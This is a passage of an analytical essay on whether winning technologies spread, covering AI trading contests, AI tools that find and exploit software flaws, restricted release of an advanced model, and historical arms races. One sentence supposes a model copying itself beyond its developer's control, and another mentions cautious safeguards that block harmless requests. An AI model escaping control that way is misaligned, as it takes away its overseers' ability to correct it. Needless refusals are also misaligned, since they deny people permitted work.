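| Claude (Anthropic) | −31% | A substantial loss |
| GPT (OpenAI) | −63% | Roughly broke even |

Qwen came first in both Alpha Arena and Hong Kong, although one passage of the Hong Kong announcement lists Kimi as having the best return. DeepSeek fell from second place in Alpha Arena to last in Hong Kong, so a fund that had copied Alpha Arena's top two models would have picked the worst trader in Hong Kong along with the best.

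Qwen's two wins are weaker evidence of skill than they seem. If the Hong Kong results had been pure chance, Qwen would still have had a one in ten chance of coming first among the ten models. The wins also came from different models, Qwen3 Max and Qwen3.5 Plus, which traded different things.

The results of Alpha Arena depended heavily on when the contest stopped. Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money by 27 October but lost most of those gains before the end. Costs also mattered. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees, equal to about three quarters of its final profit.

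Nof1 later ran four more contests in which eight models traded American technology shares for two weeks. The news site ThinkAdvisor reported in May 2026 that the models made a profit in only six of 32 results and lost about a third of the money overall. This time xAI's Grok had the best result, in a contest where the models knew how their rivals were doing.

The same article cites the blog Flat Circle's comparison of 11 such contests. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two of them. One profitable model in a contest is weak evidence of trading skill. If each of eight models had about a 19% chance of a profit, the rate in the Nof1 contests (6 in 32), and the results were independent, at least one would make money about 81% of the time.

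Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, says that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need specialised software and data around them. Azhang sells a system for building trading agents, so this is partly a sales pitch, but the results up to May support it. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

### Why short contests mislead

Investors often judge a trader by the Sharpe ratio:

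Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on a safe investment) ÷ standard deviation of returns

Standard deviation measures how much returns vary around their average. A trader who beats a safe investment by 10 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, which most fund managers would be pleased with.

To see whether a record like this could be luck, statisticians divide the average by its margin of error. The result is the t-statistic, and a common rule is to take a result seriously when t is at least 2, which a trader with no skill would reach only about 2% of the time. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of time, so if returns in different periods are independent,

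t = annual Sharpe ratio × √years

A trader with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. After two weeks, the expected t-statistic is √(2/52), or about 0.2.

Now suppose this trader competes against someone with no skill whose returns vary just as much but independently. The better trader's chance of finishing ahead depends on how long they compete:

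| Length of contest | Expected t-statistic of the better trader | Chance that the better trader wins |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.2 | 56% |
| Six weeks | 0.3 | 59% |
| One year | 1 | 76% |
| Four years | 2 | 92% |

A two-week contest is only slightly better than a coin toss at identifying the more skilled trader, and adding contestants makes the winner look more impressive without making the contest more reliable. If ten traders have no skill and their returns have an annual standard deviation of 20%, after six weeks the best will be about 10% ahead on average and the worst about 10% behind. The Hong Kong results ranged from +9.9% to −15.1%. The models' true volatility may have been quite different, but a spread of that size can occur without differences in skill.

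HKU Business School found that models that did well on its earlier reasoning tests did not necessarily trade well, and concluded that such tests are no longer enough to evaluate AI agents. The trading results are too noisy to establish this, though it may be true. Even if reasoning ability completely determined trading skill, the reasoning and trading rankings would probably disagree after six weeks of trading. The school does warn that its results cover only one short period.

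Testing a strategy on decades of past prices, the usual remedy, doesn't work for a language model, because a 2026 model's training data includes accounts of the crash of March 2020. The model has to be tested in live trading, and by the time it has a four-year record, its developer will have replaced it several times. Alibaba, for example, moved from Qwen3 Max to Qwen3.5 Plus within months.

Making more trades can help. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying, "We're right 50.75 percent of the time". If every trade wins or loses the same amount, that is an average gain of 0.015 of the stake per trade, with a standard deviation of about 1. Reaching a t-statistic of 2 then takes

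(2 ÷ 0.015)² ≈ 17,800 independent trades

A firm that makes thousands of trades a day could make this many trades within a few weeks. Gemini, the most active model that Protos mentions in the first Alpha Arena, made 238 trades. If it had had Mercer's edge, its t-statistic over those trades would have been about 0.23.

Differences in how quickly firms get feedback may explain why faster trading systems spread through the speed race, while contests between language models have not settled which one to copy. Trading firms race about 71,000 times a day to trade shares in the 350 largest British companies, so a firm that is slightly too slow finds out almost immediately. A firm that chooses a language model to make a few large bets a week could have the wrong model for years without knowing it.

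### Money follows past returns

In *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows* (1998), Sirri and Tufano found that American investors put disproportionately more money into funds that had done very well in the previous year, but were much slower to leave funds that had done badly. A winning fund therefore gains capital both from its own profits and from new customers.

Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, found little evidence that funds kept doing well because their managers were skilled at choosing shares. Differences in expenses and common patterns in share prices, such as the tendency of recent risers to keep rising for a while, explained almost all of the persistence in fund performance. The main exception was the tendency of the very worst funds to keep doing badly, which these factors did not fully explain.

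Together, these findings suggest that winning strongly affects which funds grow, but that the funds that grow are often no better than the rest. A fund that happened to use the luckiest language model could attract a lot of money, and other funds might then copy the model. The model would spread because it had won, but the average quality of trading would barely improve.

*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) offers a more favourable interpretation, in which investors can be right about a manager's skill even though the high returns don't last. If a skilled manager can find at most £10 million a year of extra profit, that is an extra 10% on a £100 million fund. Investors notice and send money until the fund reaches £1 billion, at which point the extra return is 1% and a 1% fee takes all of it.

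On either interpretation, growth reduces the advantage that caused it. The same should happen to an AI trading system as more firms adopt it, because they will all try to buy the same underpriced shares. This gives the owner of a good system a reason to keep it secret. ThinkAdvisor reports that Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at a hedge fund, expects that when language models do learn to trade profitably, "you will not hear about it for a while". Such a system could come to control a lot of capital while only one firm uses it, and it would not show up in public contests or customer counts.

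### What financial firms let AI do

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, surveyed 196 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (October 2026) and found that 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had AI agents, but only 2%, about two firms, had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents for tasks such as executing trades within the next year.

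Surveys elsewhere in Europe found similar results. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, covers more than 700 firms. They reported 836 uses of AI, of which ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. For *The Use of AI by Financial Market Participants in France* (2026), France's regulator, the AMF, asked a smaller group for details of 106 uses. Only 1% applied directly to investment services.

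These figures probably understate how much trading is automated. Some firms may not describe their older trading programs as AI, and three systems could account for a lot of trading if they belonged to very active firms. The EU survey was also voluntary and not necessarily representative, according to Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal*. A third of the firms that answered had ten employees or fewer.

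JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, which are among the largest firms, also do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Financial Times article. Human traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would protect their jobs for a while, though they have an obvious interest in believing this.

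Hendrycks expects competing firms to delegate more to AI and check it less. Few industries are as competitive as finance, and its firms have kept people in charge of trades. This is little evidence against the prediction, because the public contests suggest that an unsupervised language model would usually have lost money, so firms lost nothing by keeping their human traders. The prediction can be properly tested only once autonomous agents are profitable and cautious firms earn less than their rivals.

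AI has spread furthest in these firms' office work. The most common uses in the EU survey include drafting and summarising text, processing data and writing code. Almost half of the firms named Microsoft as their main provider of AI services, while 20% named OpenAI. Microsoft already supplies much of the software used in offices, so its lead fits the view that distribution matters more than winning, though firms weren't asked why they chose Microsoft.

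Dependence on the same suppliers also creates the danger described in *Darwinian Adverse Selection*. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three companies accounted for 79% of cloud and computing arrangements. A faulty update from one supplier could lead many firms to miscalculate their risks at the same time, including firms whose traders still approve every order.

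## Whether security tools spread because they win

Attackers and defenders search the same programs for the same flaws. A tool that finds flaws faster helps whichever side uses it, so when one side adopts it, the other has a reason to follow. Trading firms face similar pressure, because a firm that ignores a rival's faster system loses money to that rival.

### Why each side has to keep up

Suppose an attacker and a defender search a program at random, finding flaws at average rates a and d. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw first is

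a ÷ (a + d)

If the two start out equally fast and a new AI tool makes its user ten times faster, the attacker's chances are:

| | Defender without the tool | Defender with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without the tool | 50% | 9% |
| Attacker with the tool | 91% | 50% |

Each side does better with the tool, whether or not the other has it. Once both have it, they are back at 50%, like the trading firms that all bought the same faster connection. But the public benefits more from this race than from the trading firms' race in London, because flaws are found ten times sooner, and when the defender finds one first, everyone who uses the program can get the fix.

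A defender with a large lead still has reason to worry, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If the program has 20 and only the defender has the tool, the chance that the attacker is first to at least one of them is

1 − (10/11)^20 ≈ 85%

A second race starts when a flaw becomes public, since some users will take weeks to install the repair. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a Windows flaw that was already public. An organisation that takes a month to update could be exposed for nearly all of that month. Buying a tool that finds flaws won't help it much, because the delay comes from testing and installing repairs.

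Some of the demand for security tools comes before any contest has taken place. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), major companies and governments were "clamoring" for the newest models to see what they would face once attackers had something similar. If they wanted the models because they expected to lose without them, then a security tool can spread because people expect it to win, and that expectation may be wrong.

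### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public contest between such tools is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws, without human help, in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits, and the systems ran for about 143 hours. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real programs, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark.

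| What a system could submit | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves a flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| A repair that works and keeps the program's functions | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether another tool's warning is right | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking everything about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The points reflected how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. Early submissions earned up to twice as much as last-minute ones. The penalty for inaccuracy was mild, and a system that was right 40% of the time lost 13% of its total. The organisers also tested each repair against every team's proofs, so one team's proof could show that another's repair was incomplete.

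DARPA wanted systems that repair software, so it wrote the scoring to favour them. The finalists together found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Teams had found 37% in the semifinal a year earlier.

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won $4 million with 392.8 points. The security firm Trail of Bits came second with 219.4, and Theori, a team of American and Korean researchers and security professionals, came third with 210.7.

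The size of the lead is weak evidence of whose methods were best. Zhang and colleagues, who include Team Atlanta's leader, Taesoo Kim, attribute most of the gap to stability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early but then almost stopped scoring, probably because Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space and crashed their systems. Theori would have come second without its accuracy penalty. A system that used standard methods and kept running could have finished in the top three.

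Customers also want reliability, but the contest rewarded reliability on a particular set of rented machines, so the ranking is less informative for a buyer with different machines.

### What happened to the entries

To compete in the final and accept prizes, teams had to agree to release their systems as open source. DARPA (2024) said the rule was meant to speed up the technology's use by security and software developers. All seven finalists complied.

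*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half a year later, the released systems remained "largely unusable" outside the teams that built them. The teams had written them for the contest's cloud environment, which had since shut down. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and couldn't examine a new project without its original setup. Researchers couldn't take one part, such as a good repair tool, out of one system and use it in another.

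"Largely unusable" is a little strong. Trail of Bits had released a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a typical laptop, and Chin and colleagues note that three other teams provided standalone versions or instructions for running their systems locally. Chin and colleagues were also promoting their own remedy, OSS-CRS, a framework that lets people run different teams' systems on an ordinary machine and combine the results. They moved Atlantis onto it and found ten previously unknown flaws in eight projects. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, announced that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, would host the framework.

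DARPA also subsidised some of the tools' early use by offering the finalists another $1.4 million to find and repair flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the time the programme ended in March 2026, they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000 of the money.

Doing well in the final doesn't seem to have determined who found most afterwards. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, gives these totals for three teams:

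| Team | Place in the final | Flaws found since |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 1st | 25 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 4th | 62 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 6th | 22 |

The fourth-placed team was among the smallest, and AI had written over 90% of its code. The totals don't account for how serious the flaws were or how long each team searched, and they leave out anything Team Atlanta's members found elsewhere.

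In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, Kim recounts that the team considered which company to join after winning, and that several of those members chose Microsoft together. There they built MDASH, a system in which more than 100 specialised agents look for flaws and debate whether each one is real. Kim says the contest influenced all of this work, at least through its ideas and lessons. Windows developers began using MDASH and built it into their routine checks. In May, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) described a limited preview for a few outside customers.

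This looks like the strongest case of a winner spreading. Winning made the team attractive to Microsoft, which owns Windows and also GitHub, where much of the world's code is stored. But Microsoft hired people who already knew how the system worked, so it did not need the open-release rule. What spread was their experience, in a new product called MDASH. Because MDASH can switch between language models, its growth need not favour any one of them.

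Theori didn't depend on the rule either. It used its success in the contest to promote a new commercial product, Xint Code. *Announcing Xint Code* (Leano, 2025) says that the tool found critical flaws in three widely used databases and beat every human team in that category of a later competition. This is the seller's account, but a win in a second contest with different rules is better evidence of skill than the first win alone.

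The open-release rule mattered most for developers outside these organisations, who might otherwise have had no legal way to run Atlantis or improve Buttercup. But making Atlantis practical for others took a second round of engineering, led by researchers from the winning team's own university, who could have done it even if the code had been private. The rule permitted copying, but money, hiring and later engineering seem to account for more of the spread that followed.

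### Anthropic's restricted model

In April 2026, by contrast, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that would use it to secure important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to the model's system card, a document on its abilities and safety tests, the company decided not to make it generally available because of a large increase in capabilities.

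Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence two months later in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separated finding flaws from writing exploits for them. On about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

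The gain in finding flaws was harder to measure. Twenty-one notable organisations reported serious flaws at 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it, or about 3.6 times as many, in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If spending on searches also rose 3.6-fold, an older model might have produced the same increase.

The maintainers of curl could compare Mythos Preview with earlier tools because they had already used several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw.

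Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's practical advantage was fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, made a similar point in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), and added that the model scans large amounts of code much faster.

### Why Anthropic widened access

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas, according to Help Net Security. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Anthropic had charged for Mythos Preview.

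The company's stated reason was that its safeguards had become "robust enough for a general release". It said in its launch post that it had deliberately made them cautious and that they would sometimes block harmless requests.

Anthropic itself chose to let the model spread. When it announced the restriction in April, it said its eventual goal was to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", in a passage that Willison quotes. It said this would require better safeguards, and two months later it decided that it had met that condition.

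Rivals may still have affected the timing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that, to the company's knowledge, no AI developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general access. Help Net Security dates the programme's expansion to early June, so Anthropic's public position apparently changed within days. The new safeguards may have been in final testing, or Anthropic may have become more willing to accept imperfect ones. Its launch post says the company had been improving its safeguards for months, which fits either explanation.

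Competition was close. Axios reported in May that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. Epoch AI found that some comparisons with the standard GPT-5.5 had used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum. It estimated that Mythos Preview was actually about four months ahead, which would still give Anthropic little time before a rival caught up. But OpenAI also gave unrestricted access only to vetted researchers, governments and corporate partners, so Anthropic did not face a leading competitor that sold the same abilities without conditions.

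Applied here, the earlier test is whether Anthropic would still have widened access if its rivals had been unable to. The April statement suggests that it would have, since Anthropic announced that goal while it was ahead. A developer also earns more by selling to everybody than to a few hundred partners, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic cited its rivals when it changed its safety policy in February, so that change is better evidence of pressure from them.

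A developer would lose control if thieves copied the model, users got around Fable 5's safeguards, or the model copied itself. Even if the developer keeps control, the ability it hoped to restrict can spread through other people's models. Epoch AI mentions a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so those models may still be less capable than Mythos Preview. But the claim suggests that restricting one model can delay the spread of its abilities but not prevent it.

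A few months' delay helps defenders only if they repair their software in that time. Epoch AI expects that wide access to such abilities would require people to repair flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Some critics doubt the danger. CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* attributes part of the alarm to a publicity campaign aimed at influencing regulation, and argues that the major intelligence powers have probably had similar abilities for years.

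### How far defenders have adopted the tools

Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 by early June. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. At the low end of that estimate, 200,000, the programme had reached about one in a thousand. The partners are few but important, because several make software that millions of others run.

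Theori researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators of critical infrastructure. These figures count participants in particular programmes, so they don't show what share of all defenders use AI. They also exclude anyone who uses a general-purpose model on their own code.

The reasons Nighswander gives for the refusals have little to do with how well the tools perform. Some infrastructure firms didn't understand how an AI system would work in their environment, and others thought their human teams were good enough. Some wanted the tools but couldn't get permission, which Nighswander called the biggest limitation so far. Such firms lack adoption capacity, and could fall behind attackers for years even if the tools improved.

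Another obstacle is that contest tools don't always suit the equipment that needs protecting. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system to examine medical devices, because the software in them usually comes as machine code rather than the readable source code used in the contest. Infrastructure operators often run customised equipment and struggle to test repairs on it, or can't install them at all, so a tool may find a flaw that they can't fix.

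Cost also matters, but estimates vary widely. DARPA put the average cost of a task in the final at about $152. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits says that companies using Claude might spend $50,000 or $75,000 without realising it and get little useful information. Brunson's firm develops a cheaper alternative, but the uncertainty is a real problem for buyers because they can't know in advance how many flaws there are to find.

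The scarcest resource may be people who can check the results. Suppose a team receives 100 reports a week, half of them false alarms, and has time to check 20, so it confirms about ten real flaws. If a tool doubles the number of reports and half are still false alarms, the team still confirms about ten, and its queue grows. If a better tool cuts false alarms to a tenth of reports, the team confirms about 18. So the modest-sounding advantage Epoch AI found in Mythos Preview could matter more to defenders than a higher score for finding flaws.

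Too many reports can even lead defenders to end a programme they had used to find flaws. Chin and colleagues recount that curl stopped paying for reported flaws after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, complained that Google was sending valid reports without fixes.

AI-written repairs need checking too. Diecks reports that researchers on the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 by hand and found that 20% to 40% were wrong, even though all the wrong ones had passed every automated test. If 30% of repairs are wrong, a developer who accepts five without reading them has a 17% chance that all five are right. Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate systems did better in the contest, and that the top two teams had error rates of 16% to 21%. Those rates are still too high for a hospital or a power station to skip the review.

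An organisation can also benefit from these tools without adopting them. DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, points out that equipment makers routinely build open-source components into their products, so repairs to those components help even makers that refuse to use AI. A firm that refuses the tools may therefore fall behind more slowly than it would in a simple race, at least for software that other people are searching for flaws. It gets no such help with code that only it can see, and attackers may steal that code and search it with their own tools.

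## Which weapons spread in past arms races

Governments should have an even stronger reason than companies to copy whatever wins, because a country that falls behind in weapons can lose a war or even its independence, while a company that falls behind in trading or computer security usually loses money. Realists, political scientists who explain what states do mainly by their need for security, expect governments to copy what works. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that no world government protects states from each other, so a state that ignores a rival's successful methods risks defeat. If so, the armed forces of the main powers should become more alike over time.

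As with Alchian's argument about firms, this doesn't require every government to be sensible. *State building for future wars* (Taliaferro, 2006) describes the theory as holding that states must adopt similar strategies or "risk elimination as independent entities". But conquest has wiped out very few countries since 1945, so fear of defeat must explain most of the copying since then. Countries also watch each other's wars for methods that already work because innovation is hard and risky, as Defense Priorities, an American think tank, points out.

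Suppose a dispute is worth 100 points to whichever of two states wins it. With equal weapons, each has a 50% chance. A new weapon costs 20 points and gives its owner a 90% chance if the other side doesn't have it. A state's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival doesn't adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| State doesn't adopt | 50 | 10 |
| State adopts | 70 | 30 |

Each state scores 20 points more by adopting the weapon, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 30 points each. If neither had adopted it, each would have had 50. The trading firms that all bought the same faster connection were in the same position.

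The table assumes that both states can afford the weapon and use it equally well, and that the only alternative to copying is to do nothing. Taliaferro notes that states don't always copy the leading ones promptly or in the same way.

### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues that a state can adopt a new way of fighting only if it has the money to buy or build the equipment and can change how its forces recruit, train and operate. Horowitz calls this adoption-capacity theory. Al Jundi's review of the book lists countering the innovation, forming alliances and moving toward neutrality as options for states that lack either one.

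If the rival in the example already has the weapon, the state's options might look like this:

| Response | Chance of winning | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| Copy the weapon and use it well | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| Copy the weapon but use it badly | 20% | 20 | 0 |
| Build something cheap that counters it | 40% | 5 | 35 |

A weapon can beat everything else in battle and still not spread. A state that can't use it well is better off ignoring it than buying it, and even one that can may prefer a cheap counter, although the counter gives it a lower chance of winning.

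Another review of the book, Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, describes Horowitz's view that nuclear weapons are expensive but easy to absorb, because they require little reorganisation. Even a crude bomb is very powerful, and a state can build up its programme gradually. As more scientists learned how to make the weapons, the cost fell and more countries could afford them. But many countries that could have built them relied on an alliance with the United States instead.

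Suicide bombing is the opposite case, since it is inexpensive but hard for an established group to adopt. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did. Horowitz argues that older groups with several layers of decision-making find it harder to change tactics, and that each attack kills members whose skills the group needs.

This half of the theory is harder to test because organisational capacity is difficult to measure. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups to measure their flexibility. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, critics argued that age was the wrong measure and that size would be better. Without an independent measure, researchers can too easily conclude that a state or group lacked the capacity to adopt something just because it didn't.

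### Battlefleets

In the late nineteenth century, the strongest navies gathered heavily armoured ships into fleets meant to win control of the sea in a single great battle. Britain, which had the largest fleet, completed HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. It was faster than earlier battleships and carried ten of the heaviest guns instead of the usual four. Naval officers soon considered every older battleship out of date.

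Few countries could afford dreadnoughts. Herwig (2015), in *The battlefleet revolution, 1885–1914*, puts the cost of HMS *Warrior*, the most advanced warship of the early 1860s, at £265,000. *Dreadnought* cost about £1.8 million, nearly seven times as much. By 1914 Germany, the United States, Japan, France, Italy, Russia and Austria-Hungary were all building dreadnoughts, and Brazil, Argentina and Chile had ordered theirs from British or American yards. Many poorer navies relied on torpedo boats and, later, submarines, which could threaten a battleship for a small fraction of its price. According to the Strategic Studies Quarterly review, Horowitz found that battlefleets spread much as the theory predicts.

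The new design also helped Germany to catch up. *Dreadnought* made Britain's dozens of older battleships far less valuable. Germany had fewer old ships to modernise or abandon, so it could put its money into new ones. In Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies, an early lead keeps growing as more people adopt the leading technology, but Britain lost much of its lead because of its own invention.

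Other navies began building dreadnoughts before the design had been tested in a fleet battle. They had inferred from the performance of older ships, especially in Japan's victory over Russia in 1905, that heavy guns would decide future battles. The only large clash between dreadnought fleets, at Jutland in 1916, was inconclusive, and German submarines threatened Britain's supplies far more than German battleships did.

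Navies developed some similar designs independently. In March 1905, the US Congress authorised two battleships with an all-big-gun design similar to *Dreadnought*'s, seven months before work on *Dreadnought* began. Designers who face the same problem with the same technology can reach the same solution, so similar weapons don't prove that one country copied another.

### Aircraft carriers

Carriers had a much better combat record than battleships. In December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers sank or damaged all eight American battleships at Pearl Harbor. At Midway six months later, American carrier aircraft sank four of those six carriers. If battlefield success determined which weapons spread, most navies that could afford carrier fleets like America's should have built them after the war.

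Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, India, Brazil and Argentina all acquired small aircraft carriers that Britain had built or begun during the Second World War. But Horowitz distinguishes the spread of carriers from the spread of carrier warfare, which lagged far behind. To fight as the Americans did, a navy also needs pilots who can land on a moving deck, crews who can rearm aircraft quickly and safely, escorts, supply ships and officers who know how to use them all together. Most countries instead chose submarines and anti-ship missiles, which Horowitz calls a "vastly more preferred strategy".

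British submarines were an effective counter to Argentina's only aircraft carrier in the Falklands War of 1982. After one of them sank an Argentine cruiser, Argentina withdrew the carrier to port and kept it there for the rest of the war.

Many countries copied dreadnoughts before anyone had tested them in a major battle, while few could reproduce carrier warfare after it had won a war. Cost and organisation explain much of this difference, but probably not all of it. Many of the countries rich enough to build large carriers after 1945 were American allies that the US Navy already protected, so they might have chosen not to copy carrier warfare even if they had been able to.

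### Armed drones

There are too few navies for case studies to separate such explanations easily, but drones offer more cases. For *Droning On* (2017), Fuhrmann and Horowitz assembled the first systematic data on which countries had acquired drones, and used it to compare the effects of threat, type of government and technological capacity.

Countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, as realists would expect, but threats didn't explain the whole pattern. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drone programmes than countries with mixed systems of government. *Droning On* suggests that each had its own reasons. *Drone Proliferation in the Twenty-first Century* suggests that drones may appeal to democracies because they avoid the risk of losing pilots, and to authoritarian governments because they can be used for control at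 home. Technological capacity strongly predicted which countries would obtain the most sophisticated models.

A study of this kind can show that disputes and drones are correlated, but it is harder to show that one caused the other. Its advantage over most military history is that it includes countries that never acquired a drone.

The number of owners has since grown quickly. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, counted only three countries with armed drones before 2011 (the United States, Britain and Israel) and another 18 that obtained them between 2011 and 2019. By November 2026, *States operating armed MALE drones*, by the British campaign group Drone Wars, listed 54 states with large reusable ones. Drone Wars may define armed drones slightly differently from the 2020 paper, and foreign troops or contractors may be flying some of the drones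 on its list.

Much of the growth in drone sales came from new sellers. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, covers 633 transfers of military drones between 1995 and September 2023. It lists 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries by Turkey, China and the United States since 2018. Turkey made 65% of these sales, China 26% and the United States 8%. The United States had carried out thousands of drone strikes, far more than most countries, but it rarely sold armed drones because it was following an international agreement that restricts exports of missiles and large drones.

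Price probably mattered too. Croatia agreed to pay about $95 million for six Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones with weapons, maintenance and training, or about $16 million each. Canada's contract for 11 American SkyGuardians, with weapons and control stations, came to $1.8 billion, or about $164 million each. The SkyGuardian is much larger and more capable, but a country that wants to patrol its border may not need the extra capability.

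Winning also helped to sell drones. CNAS attributes Turkey's rise as a drone exporter partly to good publicity from wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, along with fast delivery. The clearest example is the loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Manufacturers had offered these since the late 1980s, but few countries showed much interest until Azerbaijan used them successfully against Armenia in 2020. Their sudden popularity after so long is hard to explain without the war, though falling prices may have contributed.

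A weapon's reputation can also last after its performance declines. Ukraine used the TB2 drone extensively in the first months of Russia's invasion in 2022 but lost at least eight, and people have reported few or no sightings since that August. Romania and Kuwait still signed contracts for TB2s in 2023, and Croatia did in 2024. These buyers may have been slow to notice the decline, or may have wanted the drone for a different job. Albania, for example, uses its TB2s to patrol its territory and borders, where they have not been shot down.

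A country can buy drones without being able to fight with them. Drone Wars suggests that Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan may have bought theirs for prestige. Niger received six TB2s before it had finished training the pilots and image analysts or building the base. A 2019 American military report suggested that crashes and maintenance problems had left Iraq with only one working Chinese CH-4 out of at least four. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale because it was reportedly unhappy with their performance.

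Building an armed drone is harder still. Indonesia cancelled its project after at least seven years, and India ended one after more than a decade. These cases fit the finding that technological capacity matters most for advanced drone models.

Small drones have lower barriers to adoption. Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* counts 16 states that used drones in 2018 and 40 in 2023. The number of non-state groups that had carried out at least one drone attack rose from 6 to 91 in the same five years. This is roughly what adoption-capacity theory would predict, since a militia can buy a small commercial drone and learn to fly it without building an air force.

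### Ten thousand years of weapons

Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, looked for patterns over a much longer period, from the Stone Age to the Industrial Revolution. They used a historical database to record, once per century, whether 373 societies in 35 regions had each of 46 military technologies, from types of armour and projectile to pack animals and fortifications.

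One of the theories they tested holds that technology grows faster when there are more people to invent things and more existing inventions to build on:

dT/dt = k × N × T

Here T is the level of technology, N is the world's population and k is a constant, so doubling the population doubles the rate of progress. Turchin and colleagues compared this with other explanations by estimating how well each factor predicted a region's military technology a century later, after allowing for its starting level. The effects below are in standard deviations:

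| Factor | Effect a century later |
|---|---|
| Spread of iron and cavalry | 0.047 |
| World population | 0.039 |
| Related language to other well-armed societies | 0.037 |
| Closeness to the Silk Routes between Europe and China | 0.027 |
| Farm productivity | 0.020 |
| Size of the society, or sophistication of its government | No consistent effect |

These effects look tiny because each covers a single century, but they can build up over many. World population is the least informative factor because it is the same for every region in any given century, so it can't explain why one region was ahead of another. Its apparent effect might also reflect anything else that grew over time. The result for farm productivity did not hold in every check.

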